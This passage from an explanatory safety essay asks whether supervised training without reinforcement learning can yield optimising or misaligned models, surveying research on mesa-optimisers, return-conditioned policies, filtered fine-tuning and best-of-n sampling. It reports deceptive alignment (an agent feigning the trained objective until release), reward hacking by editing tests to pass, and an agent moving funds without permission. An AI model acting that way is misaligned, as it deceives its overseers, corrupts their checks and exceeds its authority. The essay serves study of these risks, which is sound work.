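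Developers can correct an ordinary wrong objective by training on more varied cases, such as mazes with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where this might fail, which they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser may form a model of training in which low scores lead to changes in its weights. If its objective depends on what happens after those changes, scoring well in training helps it achieve that objective, whatever the objective is.

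Their example is an agent that runs five times on a small grid, twice in training and three times after release. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective to A and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on all three later runs. The agent therefore achieves its own objective best by going to A until training ends.

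Deceptive alignment requires a mesa-objective that extends beyond the next weight update. The network must also have some model of what training selects for and predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. Hubinger and colleagues argue that deceptive alignment is possible, but not that it is the likely result of training.

A lasting objective seems to be the hardest requirement for pretraining to meet. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour such an objective, but suggest that tasks where an agent's actions permanently affect later episodes might do so. Pretraining has no such tasks, so a lasting objective would have to be a by-product of something that training does reward, such as predicting people who have lasting aims.

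### Replies for the supervised case

Cohen and Hutter argue that good imitation is safe and, in doing so, reply to several versions of the worry that supervised training can build an optimiser inside the network. They say Hubinger considers the argument valid for any kind of machine learning, but object that examples about RL agents are weak evidence about imitation learners.

The first version comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about, so a network may contain a subagent that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. Control over humanity would help with most goals, so the subagent might seek it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent needs to know only how its choices affect the network's computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. It could instead believe that its choices change the state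 of a particular computer on Earth, and so might affect the world in other ways. But that belief is more complicated, and nothing in the subagent's experience supports it. Even if the subagent knows a lot about Earth, it also has to evaluate choices that it will not make, and it needs an extra rule about how those choices would affect the world.

This reply assumes that the subagent prefers the simplest model that fits its experience, that it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation, and that it cares only about the current prediction. A critic could deny the first assumption because the training text describes how AI systems run on computers and influence people. The second holds in pretraining but fails for a model that uses tools and reads the results. The third is harder to dismiss, because a subagent that learns about the outside world still has little reason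 to take it over if it cares only about predicting the next token.

In the second version, the network uses a planning routine to imitate people who plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a routine returns a plan without carrying it out, but they discuss an exception. If the routine's available actions are to write values into the computer's memory, where its answer goes anyway, then returning the plan also carries it out. They argue that imitating people never requires a routine with those actions, because people's plans consist of actions like typing and sending emails. Their argument assumes that the actions in the simulated plan differ from the network's own outputs, which a critic can deny for an AI assistant with tools.

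Cohen and Hutter give two arguments against expecting deceptive alignment in an imitation learner. The first is that a subagent in the network need not believe that the world continues after the next weight update, or regard the updated network as itself. The second is that training would erode a deceptive subagent anyway. They argue that such a network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent only has to approve the subimitator's answer every time. A part that approves every answer automatically could do this just as well, so training should simplify the subagent away or reuse its weights for something that improves prediction.

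This reply depends on how much gradient still reaches the subagent. Suppose a network takes a share *g* of its output from the subimitator and the rest from the subagent's own plan, with *g* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−s</sup>). The gradient on the score *s* then contains the factor *g*(1 − *g*). When *s* is 2, *g* is 0.88 and the factor is 0.105, but when *s* is 10, *g* is 0.99995 and the factor is 0.000045. Prediction training therefore pushes the subagent to approve, but the push almost disappears once *s* is large. By then, the weights that hold the subagent's goal barely affect the output, so the loss hardly changes them. Hubinger and colleagues expect an objective in this position to stay fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster networks.

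The reply therefore depends on some such pressure. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is a common source. If it multiplies weights by 0.9999 per step, an unused weight falls to about 0.005% of its original size after 100,000 steps. That supports Cohen and Hutter, but only for weights with no other use. A critic could say that predicting how ambitious people behave also requires the weights behind the subagent's goal, so training would maintain them.

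Cohen and Hutter compare such overlap to that in a network that identifies both images and music. If developers stop training the network on music, its ability to identify music will decline as the weights adapt to images. They expect deception to decline in the same way, but admit that the argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

### Evidence of search inside networks

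Researchers have since looked for optimisation inside trained networks. The simplest cases are networks that learn from the examples in their prompt. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites several of these studies, including work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues on transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that carry out gradient descent in context. These were small research models trained without RL to predict the answers to regression problems.

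Suppose the prompt contains pairs (*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) and a new input *x*, and the task is to find a number *w* such that *wx*<sub>i</sub> is close to *y*<sub>i</sub>. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with step size *η*, leads to the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \, (x_i \cdot x)$$

A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, weights each earlier answer by the matching product, and multiplies the sum by *η*. If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and *η* is 0.2, the output is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double the input". The layer's weights stay the same, so the learning happens in the values that the network computes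 as it reads.

Jenner and colleagues looked for something similar in the network of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. This network is more complex, and its developers had not built it for such research. The full program combines the network with an external search, but they used only the network, which processes a position once and assigns a probability to each move. It has 109 million weights in 15 layers and plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not.

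In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal values for one square into its run on the original board. Copying the values for the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

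They also trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random weights. In another test, they blocked a single connection that carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the probability of the correct move at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%.

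The findings are strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. That comparison is what they mean by "search", and roughly what the word means in the definition of a mesa-optimiser. The network may instead use rules of thumb to pick one promising line and follow it.

The network's training also falls between supervised and reinforcement learning. Jenner and colleagues say that developers trained this version by supervised learning on the results of searches by an earlier model. Those results came from a system that had improved by playing against itself. This case shows that training a network to match given answers can build look-ahead into it, but not whether records of human games would have been enough.

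The network does not always play the winning move it has found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. On 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but its final choice was a different move. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still representing the winning line.

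In 87% of these puzzles, the winning move involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had a general bias towards safe play. When they altered the network's internal values to counteract this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the winning move, so the errors came from the network rather than the objective. Training on a single prediction loss can therefore produce both a planning algorithm and a habit that overrides it. This makes finding an optimiser inside a network weaker evidence that the optimiser controls what the network does.

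There is also evidence that language models prepare for later words. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pal and others of GPT-J, a language model trained without RL. It found that the model's internal values at one token can be used to partly predict the tokens after the next one. Jenner and colleagues note that the study did not focus on whether information about later tokens influences the current one, the central question in their chess experiments. They also say their own chess results do not allow immediate conclusions about language models.

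### Search within a task and a lasting goal

Each of these searches has an objective that covers only the current task. The regression network fits the examples in one prompt and starts again with the next. The chess network works out a good move in one position. It does not play worse in one game to get easier opponents in later games, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it represents later games. A network can be a mesa-optimiser in this sense without having any reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources.

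To have a lasting goal about the world, a system must also have preferences about outcomes beyond its current answer and keep them roughly the same from one task to the next, as the agent in the grid example does. A test like Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma could help to show whether a system has such a goal.

A lasting goal is more dangerous in a network that can search well, because the network can find better plans for achieving it. The goal could also come from the prompt. A language model playing a character with a ten-year plan can search for the next step each time it answers, as long as the plan stays in its input. Each search would end with that answer, but the answers together could still serve one distant outcome if the model stays consistent from step to step.

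### Whether capable models stay coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal. They ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

When three robots try to stop exactly on a line, for example, bias is how far their average stopping point is from the line, and variance is how much their stopping points differ from each other. Error-incoherence is defined as the variance divided by the total error.

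| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 cm past the line | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cm or 5 cm past it, equally often | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 3 cm before or 3 cm past it, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first robot behaves as if it had the wrong target. The third has the right target on average but can't hit it.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. All the models tested were reasoning models, which the paper describes as trained with RL, so the results do not show how a model trained only on prediction would behave.

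The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly in most cases. Averaging several attempts reduced it more, since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. However, an agent often cannot do this in the real world, where it may be unable to undo an action and try again.

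Larger models did not consistently make more coherent errors. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent as models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, although this trend was noisy. The paper also includes a survey in which one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

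One experiment used no RL. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate steepest descent, a method that repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers a function fastest. The function was

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

which is lowest at *x* = *b*. The matrix *A* makes it 50 times more steeply curved in one direction than in another, like a long, narrow valley. The training data paired points in the valley with the next step that a hand-written optimiser took from there. The transformers read these numbers as digits and learned to predict the digits of the step. After training, each model had to follow its own steps from a new starting point.

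Larger models got closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error came from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. Small errors can build up because each predicted step determines the next input.

They also offer a general reason to expect incoherence. A language model that writes text is a dynamical system, meaning that its next state follows from its current one by some rule. The systems that steadily reduce a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. In a summary of the paper, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They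 therefore do not expect AI systems to become coherent optimisers without considerable effort.

Even so, they do not dismiss over-optimisation. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people wanted. They expect that, if developers choose a poor objective, the second part will account for most of the bias as models become more capable. They therefore consider research on flawed training objectives relatively more important.

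In a February 2026 forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a poor guide to danger. By its definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails, and a rock is perfectly coherent. He also quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply to the measure-zero argument, which is that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training produces them because it does not pick systems at random. This reply seems to refute the mathematical version of the argument. The weaker claim that coherence takes effort still stands, but developers are making that effort when they train models for long tasks.

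In a reply to the post, a member of the research team accepted some of the criticism and explained that the paper measures whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, not how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. If a model competently pursued a different wrong goal in each of ten attempts, most of its error could count as variance, even though every attempt was goal-directed. A model could also behave inconsistently while pursuing one lasting goal by a different route each time.

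*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that answers may vary more after long reasoning because a long argument can make more of the possible answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. The variation would then come from the questions rather than from how coherent the models are. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes, which need different fixes.

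RobertM also doubts that the steepest-descent experiment reveals much about misaligned AI, since the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. The experiment shows that prediction training can teach a network to imitate an optimiser's steps, though long runs are less reliable. But every training example pointed towards the same kind of target, so the experiment could not test whether a network would competently pursue a different one.

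## Optimising for outcomes without a reinforcement learning algorithm

A system can pursue an outcome even if its network runs no search, because developers can select for that outcome from outside the network. They can train the network on recorded actions labelled with their results, then prompt it for actions that lead to a good result. They can also train it only on successful attempts, or have it generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. These methods all favour actions based on their results, without needing an RL algorithm.

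### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known version of the first method in *Decision Transformer*. The training data are recordings of an agent's states, actions and rewards. At each step, a program adds up the rewards from that point to the end of the episode and places the sum, called the return-to-go, before the state. The network then learns to predict each recorded action from everything earlier in the sequence, including the return-to-go. The training loss is the ordinary one for imitation, which does not favour high returns. If an action led to low rewards, the network learns to predict it after a low return-to-go.

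The operator chooses which return to request when the system is in use. Given a high requested return and the current state, the network outputs an action that the recorded agents tended to take when such a return followed. If the requested return was 10 and the action earns 3, the program lowers the request to 7 and the network outputs the next action.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a game with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The player gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data were 10,000 episodes of random actions, and random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A network that imitated all the episodes succeeded 1.6% of the time, and a standard RL algorithm for recorded data succeeded 13.3% of the time. Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, and a network that imitated only the successful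 episodes did about as well, at 95.1%.

The data contained no competent player to imitate. In the few random episodes that succeeded, the player had always picked up the key, so asking the network for success made it pick up the key too. This is a problem for the argument that supervised training keeps a network close to whoever produced the data. In the video game *Seaquest*, the network even beat the best recorded return when asked for a higher one. In another game, *Qbert*, however, the method scored 15 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while the RL algorithm scored 104.

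The hospital example shows how the method could over-optimise. If managers had tried the five plans at random and recorded the proxy scores, a network trained on those records would delete the waiting list when asked for a score of 10 and open a day unit when asked for 7. The requested score therefore limits how far the system optimises the proxy, whereas an algorithm that simply maximises reward has no such limit.

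Many RL algorithms learn to estimate the value of each action and then pick actions with high estimates, which exploits any errors in the estimates. Chen and colleagues also suggest that Decision Transformer may avoid this kind of over-optimisation because it doesn't optimise against a learned estimate. But that gives no protection if the recorded reward is itself a bad measure, as it is in the hospital.

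### When a good result was only luck

Conditioning on success can fail badly when results depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The records contain 500 episodes of each choice, and 50 of the gambles succeeded, as expected.

| Return requested | Matching episodes | What the network does | Average return |
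|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50, all gambles | Gambles | 1 |
| 5 | 500, all sure payments | Takes the sure 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 450, all gambles | Gambles | 1 |

The network gambles when asked for 10 because everyone who got 10 had gambled. It does the same when asked for 0. The 450 losing gambles are in the training data, but they have a different label, so they do not affect what the network does when asked for 10. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

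Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analysed this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their example, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also sometimes pays 1, so a network asked for 1 takes that gamble a third of the time, and the network's average return is −0.17. They prove that a network trained this way can reliably reach a requested result only if knowing the result gives no extra information about how the chance events turned out.

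Their remedy is to sort episodes into groups, chosen so that knowing an episode's group does not help to predict the environment's chance events, and to label each episode with its group's average return. In the example with the sure 5, the gambles would form one group, labelled 1, and the sure payments another, labelled 5. The highest return anyone could request would then be 5, and the network would take the sure payment. On the puzzle game *2048*, where the maximum score was 1, the remedy scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for Decision Transformer and 0.70 for an RL algorithm. The policy still learns by supervised training, and the labels determine whether it favours lucky outcomes or high expected returns.

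*DT-JEPA* (2026) summarises this research and describes successors that condition on other information, such as a demonstration of the task or a desired future state. It concludes that the choice of conditioning information is central to how well these policies generalise.

### Treating every failure as a success at something else

A network can also learn to reach goals without being given a reward. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) explain the method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. For example, a robot might set out for point B but end up at point C. The trip still demonstrates how to reach C, so a program relabels it with C as its goal, and the network learns to predict the recorded actions from the states and the new label. The robot then uses the updated network to make more trips, which provide the next round of data.

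Every update here uses a supervised loss, but the dataset isn't fixed, because the network being trained controls where the robot goes and so which examples it learns from next. Theorem 1 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore does not apply to the process as a whole. The finished network is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because it takes different actions when given a different destination.

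The relabelling discards some information. If the robot tends to wander left, every trip becomes a successful demonstration of reaching somewhere on the left, which strengthens the habit. Zhang and colleagues add a second loss that also scores each trip against its original goal. The system decides whether C was close enough to B using a similarity measure, which it learns by observing which states tend to occur close together in time. In their tests, this version matched or beat leading methods, including some that use RL, and still needed no external reward.

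### Predicting how another agent learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used only a prediction loss to train a transformer that gets better at a new task by trying it, which Decision Transformer does not do. They ran an RL algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each learner's whole history, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained the transformer to predict the learner's next action from the history so far. Because the learner improves over time, the transformer can predict its later actions well only by modelling how it improves in response to rewards.

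In one test, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of nine by nine squares. It could observe only its position and whether it had just received a reward. Laskin and colleagues put the trained transformer in rooms with new goals and fed its own actions and rewards back to it as input. It explored, found the goal and then returned to it in later episodes, although its weights never changed. A harder version with an invisible key and door had 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which had appeared in training. The transformer became nearly optimal on tasks that were mostly not in the training data.

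The same network trained only on recordings of experts failed to explore and learn in most settings. When its input began with a mediocre agent's history, it mostly continued at that level, whereas the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. The latter network began to improve when its input held about one episode, and needed two to four episodes to learn nearly optimally. Both networks used the same loss function, so the difference came from whether the training data and the input showed improvement.

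This does not show that the transformer wants reward. According to Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, the best possible predictor follows the rule

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, M)$$

where *x* is the history, *a* an action and *M* a possible task. The network works out which tasks fit the history and then acts as the original algorithm would in those tasks. It copies a learner, so it also inherits that learner's weaknesses. Ma and colleagues found that their own version was held back in the key-and-door task because the RL algorithm behind the data performed poorly there. Their main improvement was a compressed memory, which let the network keep what it had learned about a set of slot machines through 200 irrelevant steps, although it had trained with interruptions of only 50.

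*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. A network with 928 million weights learned to predict what a skilled demonstrator would have done in each recorded situation. On most kinds of training task, the network improved from one episode to the next without any examples in its input. The researchers also tested it on 46 tasks it had never seen, with recordings of a demonstrator in its input. It matched the demonstrator in driving and in one set of control problems, and reached 78% of the demonstrator's level in managing a city's energy use.

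These systems are weaker evidence than the random episodes in the key-and-door game. Laskin and colleagues used RL to produce the histories, so their experiment shows that prediction can transfer reward-seeking behaviour from one system to another. In the key-and-door game, the random player had learned nothing, so the competence came entirely from labelling its actions with their results.

### Training on a model's own successes

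Language model developers commonly use the second method. The model attempts a task many times, a program discards the failed attempts, and the model trains on the rest with the usual prediction loss. This is called filtered or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several well-known versions, including STaR and ReST. The method is close to RL, as a short derivation shows.

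Let *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the answer *y*, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The success rate is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the success rate, which is the policy gradient for this reward, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

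After filtering, a passing answer makes up a share *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/*J* of the data, and a failing one makes up none. Fine-tuning on these data raises the average log-probability of the kept answers. At the start of training, its expected gradient is therefore

$$\sum_y \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)}{J(\theta)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{J(\theta)} \nabla_\theta J$$

The supervised gradient equals the policy gradient multiplied by 1/*J*, where *J* is the model's success rate, so the two point in the same direction. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the supervised gradient is 20 times as long, which a developer could cancel by taking smaller steps. With many prompts, the directions still match if the developer pools all the successes. If the developer keeps the same number of successes for each prompt, hard prompts get more weight than they would under the plain policy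 gradient.

The two methods match exactly only while the data come from the current model. After a few updates, the old samples no longer represent what the model would write. The developer can maintain the match by drawing new samples after every update, but if they train on one batch for a long time, the methods increasingly differ.

A bound describes what happens in between. Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that such training maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when the reward is sparse, meaning that most attempts earn nothing. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the bound without a constant that does not affect training. With the constant included, it is

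$$J(\theta) \geq c\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the model that produced the samples, *c* is its success rate, and *D*<sup>+</sup> is the set of its successes. The bound follows from the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. If *c* is 5% and training makes every successful answer more likely by the same factor, the numbers are as follows.

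| Successful answers become more likely by a factor of | Actual success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues note that the bound is exact at first and loosens as the model moves away from its starting point. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving the kept examples different weights, and report that this small change makes supervised fine-tuning competitive with more advanced RL algorithms.

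Filtering also makes cheating more common if the filter cannot detect it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to repair a program. Six repair it, two edit the tests to make them pass, and 92 fail. The filter keeps the first eight. A model that learns to match those eight will edit the tests 25% of the time, up from 2%, even though every update used the same loss as pretraining.

### Why imitation of fixed data is different

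Some researchers have gone further and described all supervised fine-tuning as a kind of RL. For a single expert answer *y*\*, the supervised gradient can be written as

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the answer exactly matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The expression has the form of a policy gradient in which only an exact match earns a reward, so *GFT* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning a degenerate form of RL. But the reward is also divided by the probability the model gave the answer, so the reward for a match is 2 if that probability was a half and 1,000 if it was one in a thousand. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) presents the RL description only as a way of analysing the training.

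This equivalence matters much less for safety than the one for filtered samples, because the "reward" in the formula measures only agreement with the data, not the consequences of an answer. A model would get the same reward for matching an expert's answer that caused a disaster as for matching a good one. Outcomes influence supervised training only when somebody uses them to choose or label the examples.

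### Picking the best of many answers

The third method, best-of-*n* sampling, does not change the model's weights. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a scorer such as a reward model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With unlimited samples, this would find the highest-scoring answer the model can write.

Researchers measure how far such a procedure moves from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new procedure makes the answers it produces. For best-of-*n*, this can be worked out without knowing anything about the model or the scorer. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. If no two answers have the same score, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The best of *n* samples has the density *nu*<sup>n−1</sup>, so

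$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm). For *n* = 1,000, it is about 5.9 nats. The distance grows slowly because the density is never more than *n*, so best-of-*n* can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as before.

That can still be enough to over-optimise. In the earlier example from *Optimal Use of Preferences*, a generator had three possible outputs, and the least acceptable one was rare but had the highest reward. Applying best-of-*n* to that generator gives the following averages.

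| Number of samples | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. True acceptability peaks at four samples, and at a hundred it is well below its starting value. No weights changed, and the generator could be a base model with no RL training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-*n* with RL directly in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised answers against a proxy, and checked them with the gold model. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted the curves

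$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the method and the size of the proxy model. Both curves rise and then fall. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for example, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. RL moved much further from the original model to achieve a similar improvement, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods. But both methods over-optimised, and best-of-*n* did so without any training of the model that wrote the answers.

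Later theory supports this. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues proved that best-of-*n* can perform optimally with the right number of samples if the original model is likely enough to write good answers. They also proved that it suffers from reward hacking when *n* is too large, so using more computing power can make the answers worse unless something limits the selection.

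### Feedback while a system is running

An agent can also improve its results by reading about the effects of its earlier actions. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). They define in-context reward hacking as a model optimising an objective while in use and causing harmful side effects in the process. The model's weights stay the same, and the optimisation happens through the text it reads.

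"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" describes two ways a language model can over-optimise a goal through feedback. In the first, the model keeps revising its output. An agent told to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets and how well they did, then writes more controversial ones, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In the second, the model changes its approach after an obstacle. For example, an agent that cannot pay an invoice because the account is short of funds may move money from another account without permission. A test with one prompt and one answer would miss both problems, because the harm appears only after the agent has received feedback.

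The other paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), by Jane Pan and colleagues, replaced the outside world with a second language model. In each round, one model edited an essay and the other gave it comments and a score. The editing raised the essays' scores more than it improved their quality, as judged by humans. The size of this gap depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared.

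In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested language models for the runaway behaviour usually associated with RL agents. Some tasks asked a model to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body regulates its temperature, and others asked it to balance several objectives. Models often did these tasks correctly for a while, then began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others. Misunderstanding the instructions does not seem to explain the change, since the models had understood the task at first. They may have been repeating a pattern from their own recent output, in which case the behaviour would resemble maximisation without involving a goal.

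All three studies tested the kind of assistant that developers usually train partly with RL. They show that a finished model can over-optimise without further training, but RL may have given the models this tendency. Running the same experiments on a base model, or on a model with only supervised fine-tuning, would show whether the tendency depends on RL.

### Whether RL is the right boundary

These methods suggest that the important distinction is whether something selects actions by their outcomes, whatever developers call the algorithm. Most of the methods use a reward, so one could argue that they are RL under another name, and the derivation above largely supports this for filtered fine-tuning. But that boundary would not match how developers use the terms "supervised learning" and "RL". A developer can truthfully report using only supervised fine-tuning after selecting the data by outcome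 as strictly as an RL algorithm would. Theorem 1 does not help either. The eight passing programs are a fixed dataset, so training on them counts as safe under the theorem, even though the first update points in the direction of the policy gradient.

A defender could also argue that RL is much stronger. Best-of-*n* needs about a billion samples to find an answer that the model writes once in a billion attempts. Filtered fine-tuning is stronger than best-of-*n* but, according to *Agent Q* (2024), still tends to do worse than standard RL at generating text, particularly in reasoning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers an explanation for part of RL's advantage. On some problems, good answers are easier to recognise than to produce, so training can first learn a fairly simple scorer. RL then has to search only among the policies that are best according to such a scorer,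 which takes less data.

This is a good reason to worry more about RL in practice, and presumably why developers use it. But repeated filtering can also optimise very strongly, so this doesn't show a difference in kind. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, a scorer keeps the better half of all the answers, and the model trains on those until it matches them exactly. After 20 rounds, it would write only answers that were originally in the top millionth, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about 1,050,000. Real training would fall short of this because networks fit their data imperfectly and the answers become less varied. But the optimisation comes from repeated selection and retraining, which a developer can do with a supervised loss.

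The defender's better argument is that optimising without RL need not leave a preference for high returns in the network. Removing the scorer from best-of-*n* leaves the original model unchanged. A Decision Transformer has learned to produce low returns as well as high ones, so it arguably has no preference for high returns until someone requests them. RL trains the whole network towards high returns and does nothing to preserve its ability to do anything else. This difference matters for hidden goals, which would have to be in the weights to persist across tasks. It matters less for the damage a system can do while running, because a request for the highest possible return can lead to the same actions as a preference for it. The argument does not cover filtered fine-tuning, which also changes the weights.

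A network can also learn to pursue goals without selection by outcome, by imitating people who pursue them. Selection lets a network do better than the people or programs that produced its data, as the network did when it learned to find the key from random episodes. But some RL selects very cautiously. MONA, for instance, gives an action credit only for its immediate result and for whether people approve of it.

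Knowing what a developer selected for, over what period, and among how many alternatives is therefore more informative than knowing whether it used RL. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model on salespeople's conversations, with the same loss and the same number of examples. One uses a random sample. The other keeps only the conversations that brought in the most money over the following year, has the fine-tuned model hold new conversations, and repeats the selection and training every year. Both companies can say they never used RL, but the second has trained its model to maximise revenue.

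## What experiments and incidents show about trained models

One way to test whether harmful behaviour requires RL is to train a model further with only a supervised loss and look for behaviour that was not in the new examples. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI did this in 2025 and found something they were not looking for.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

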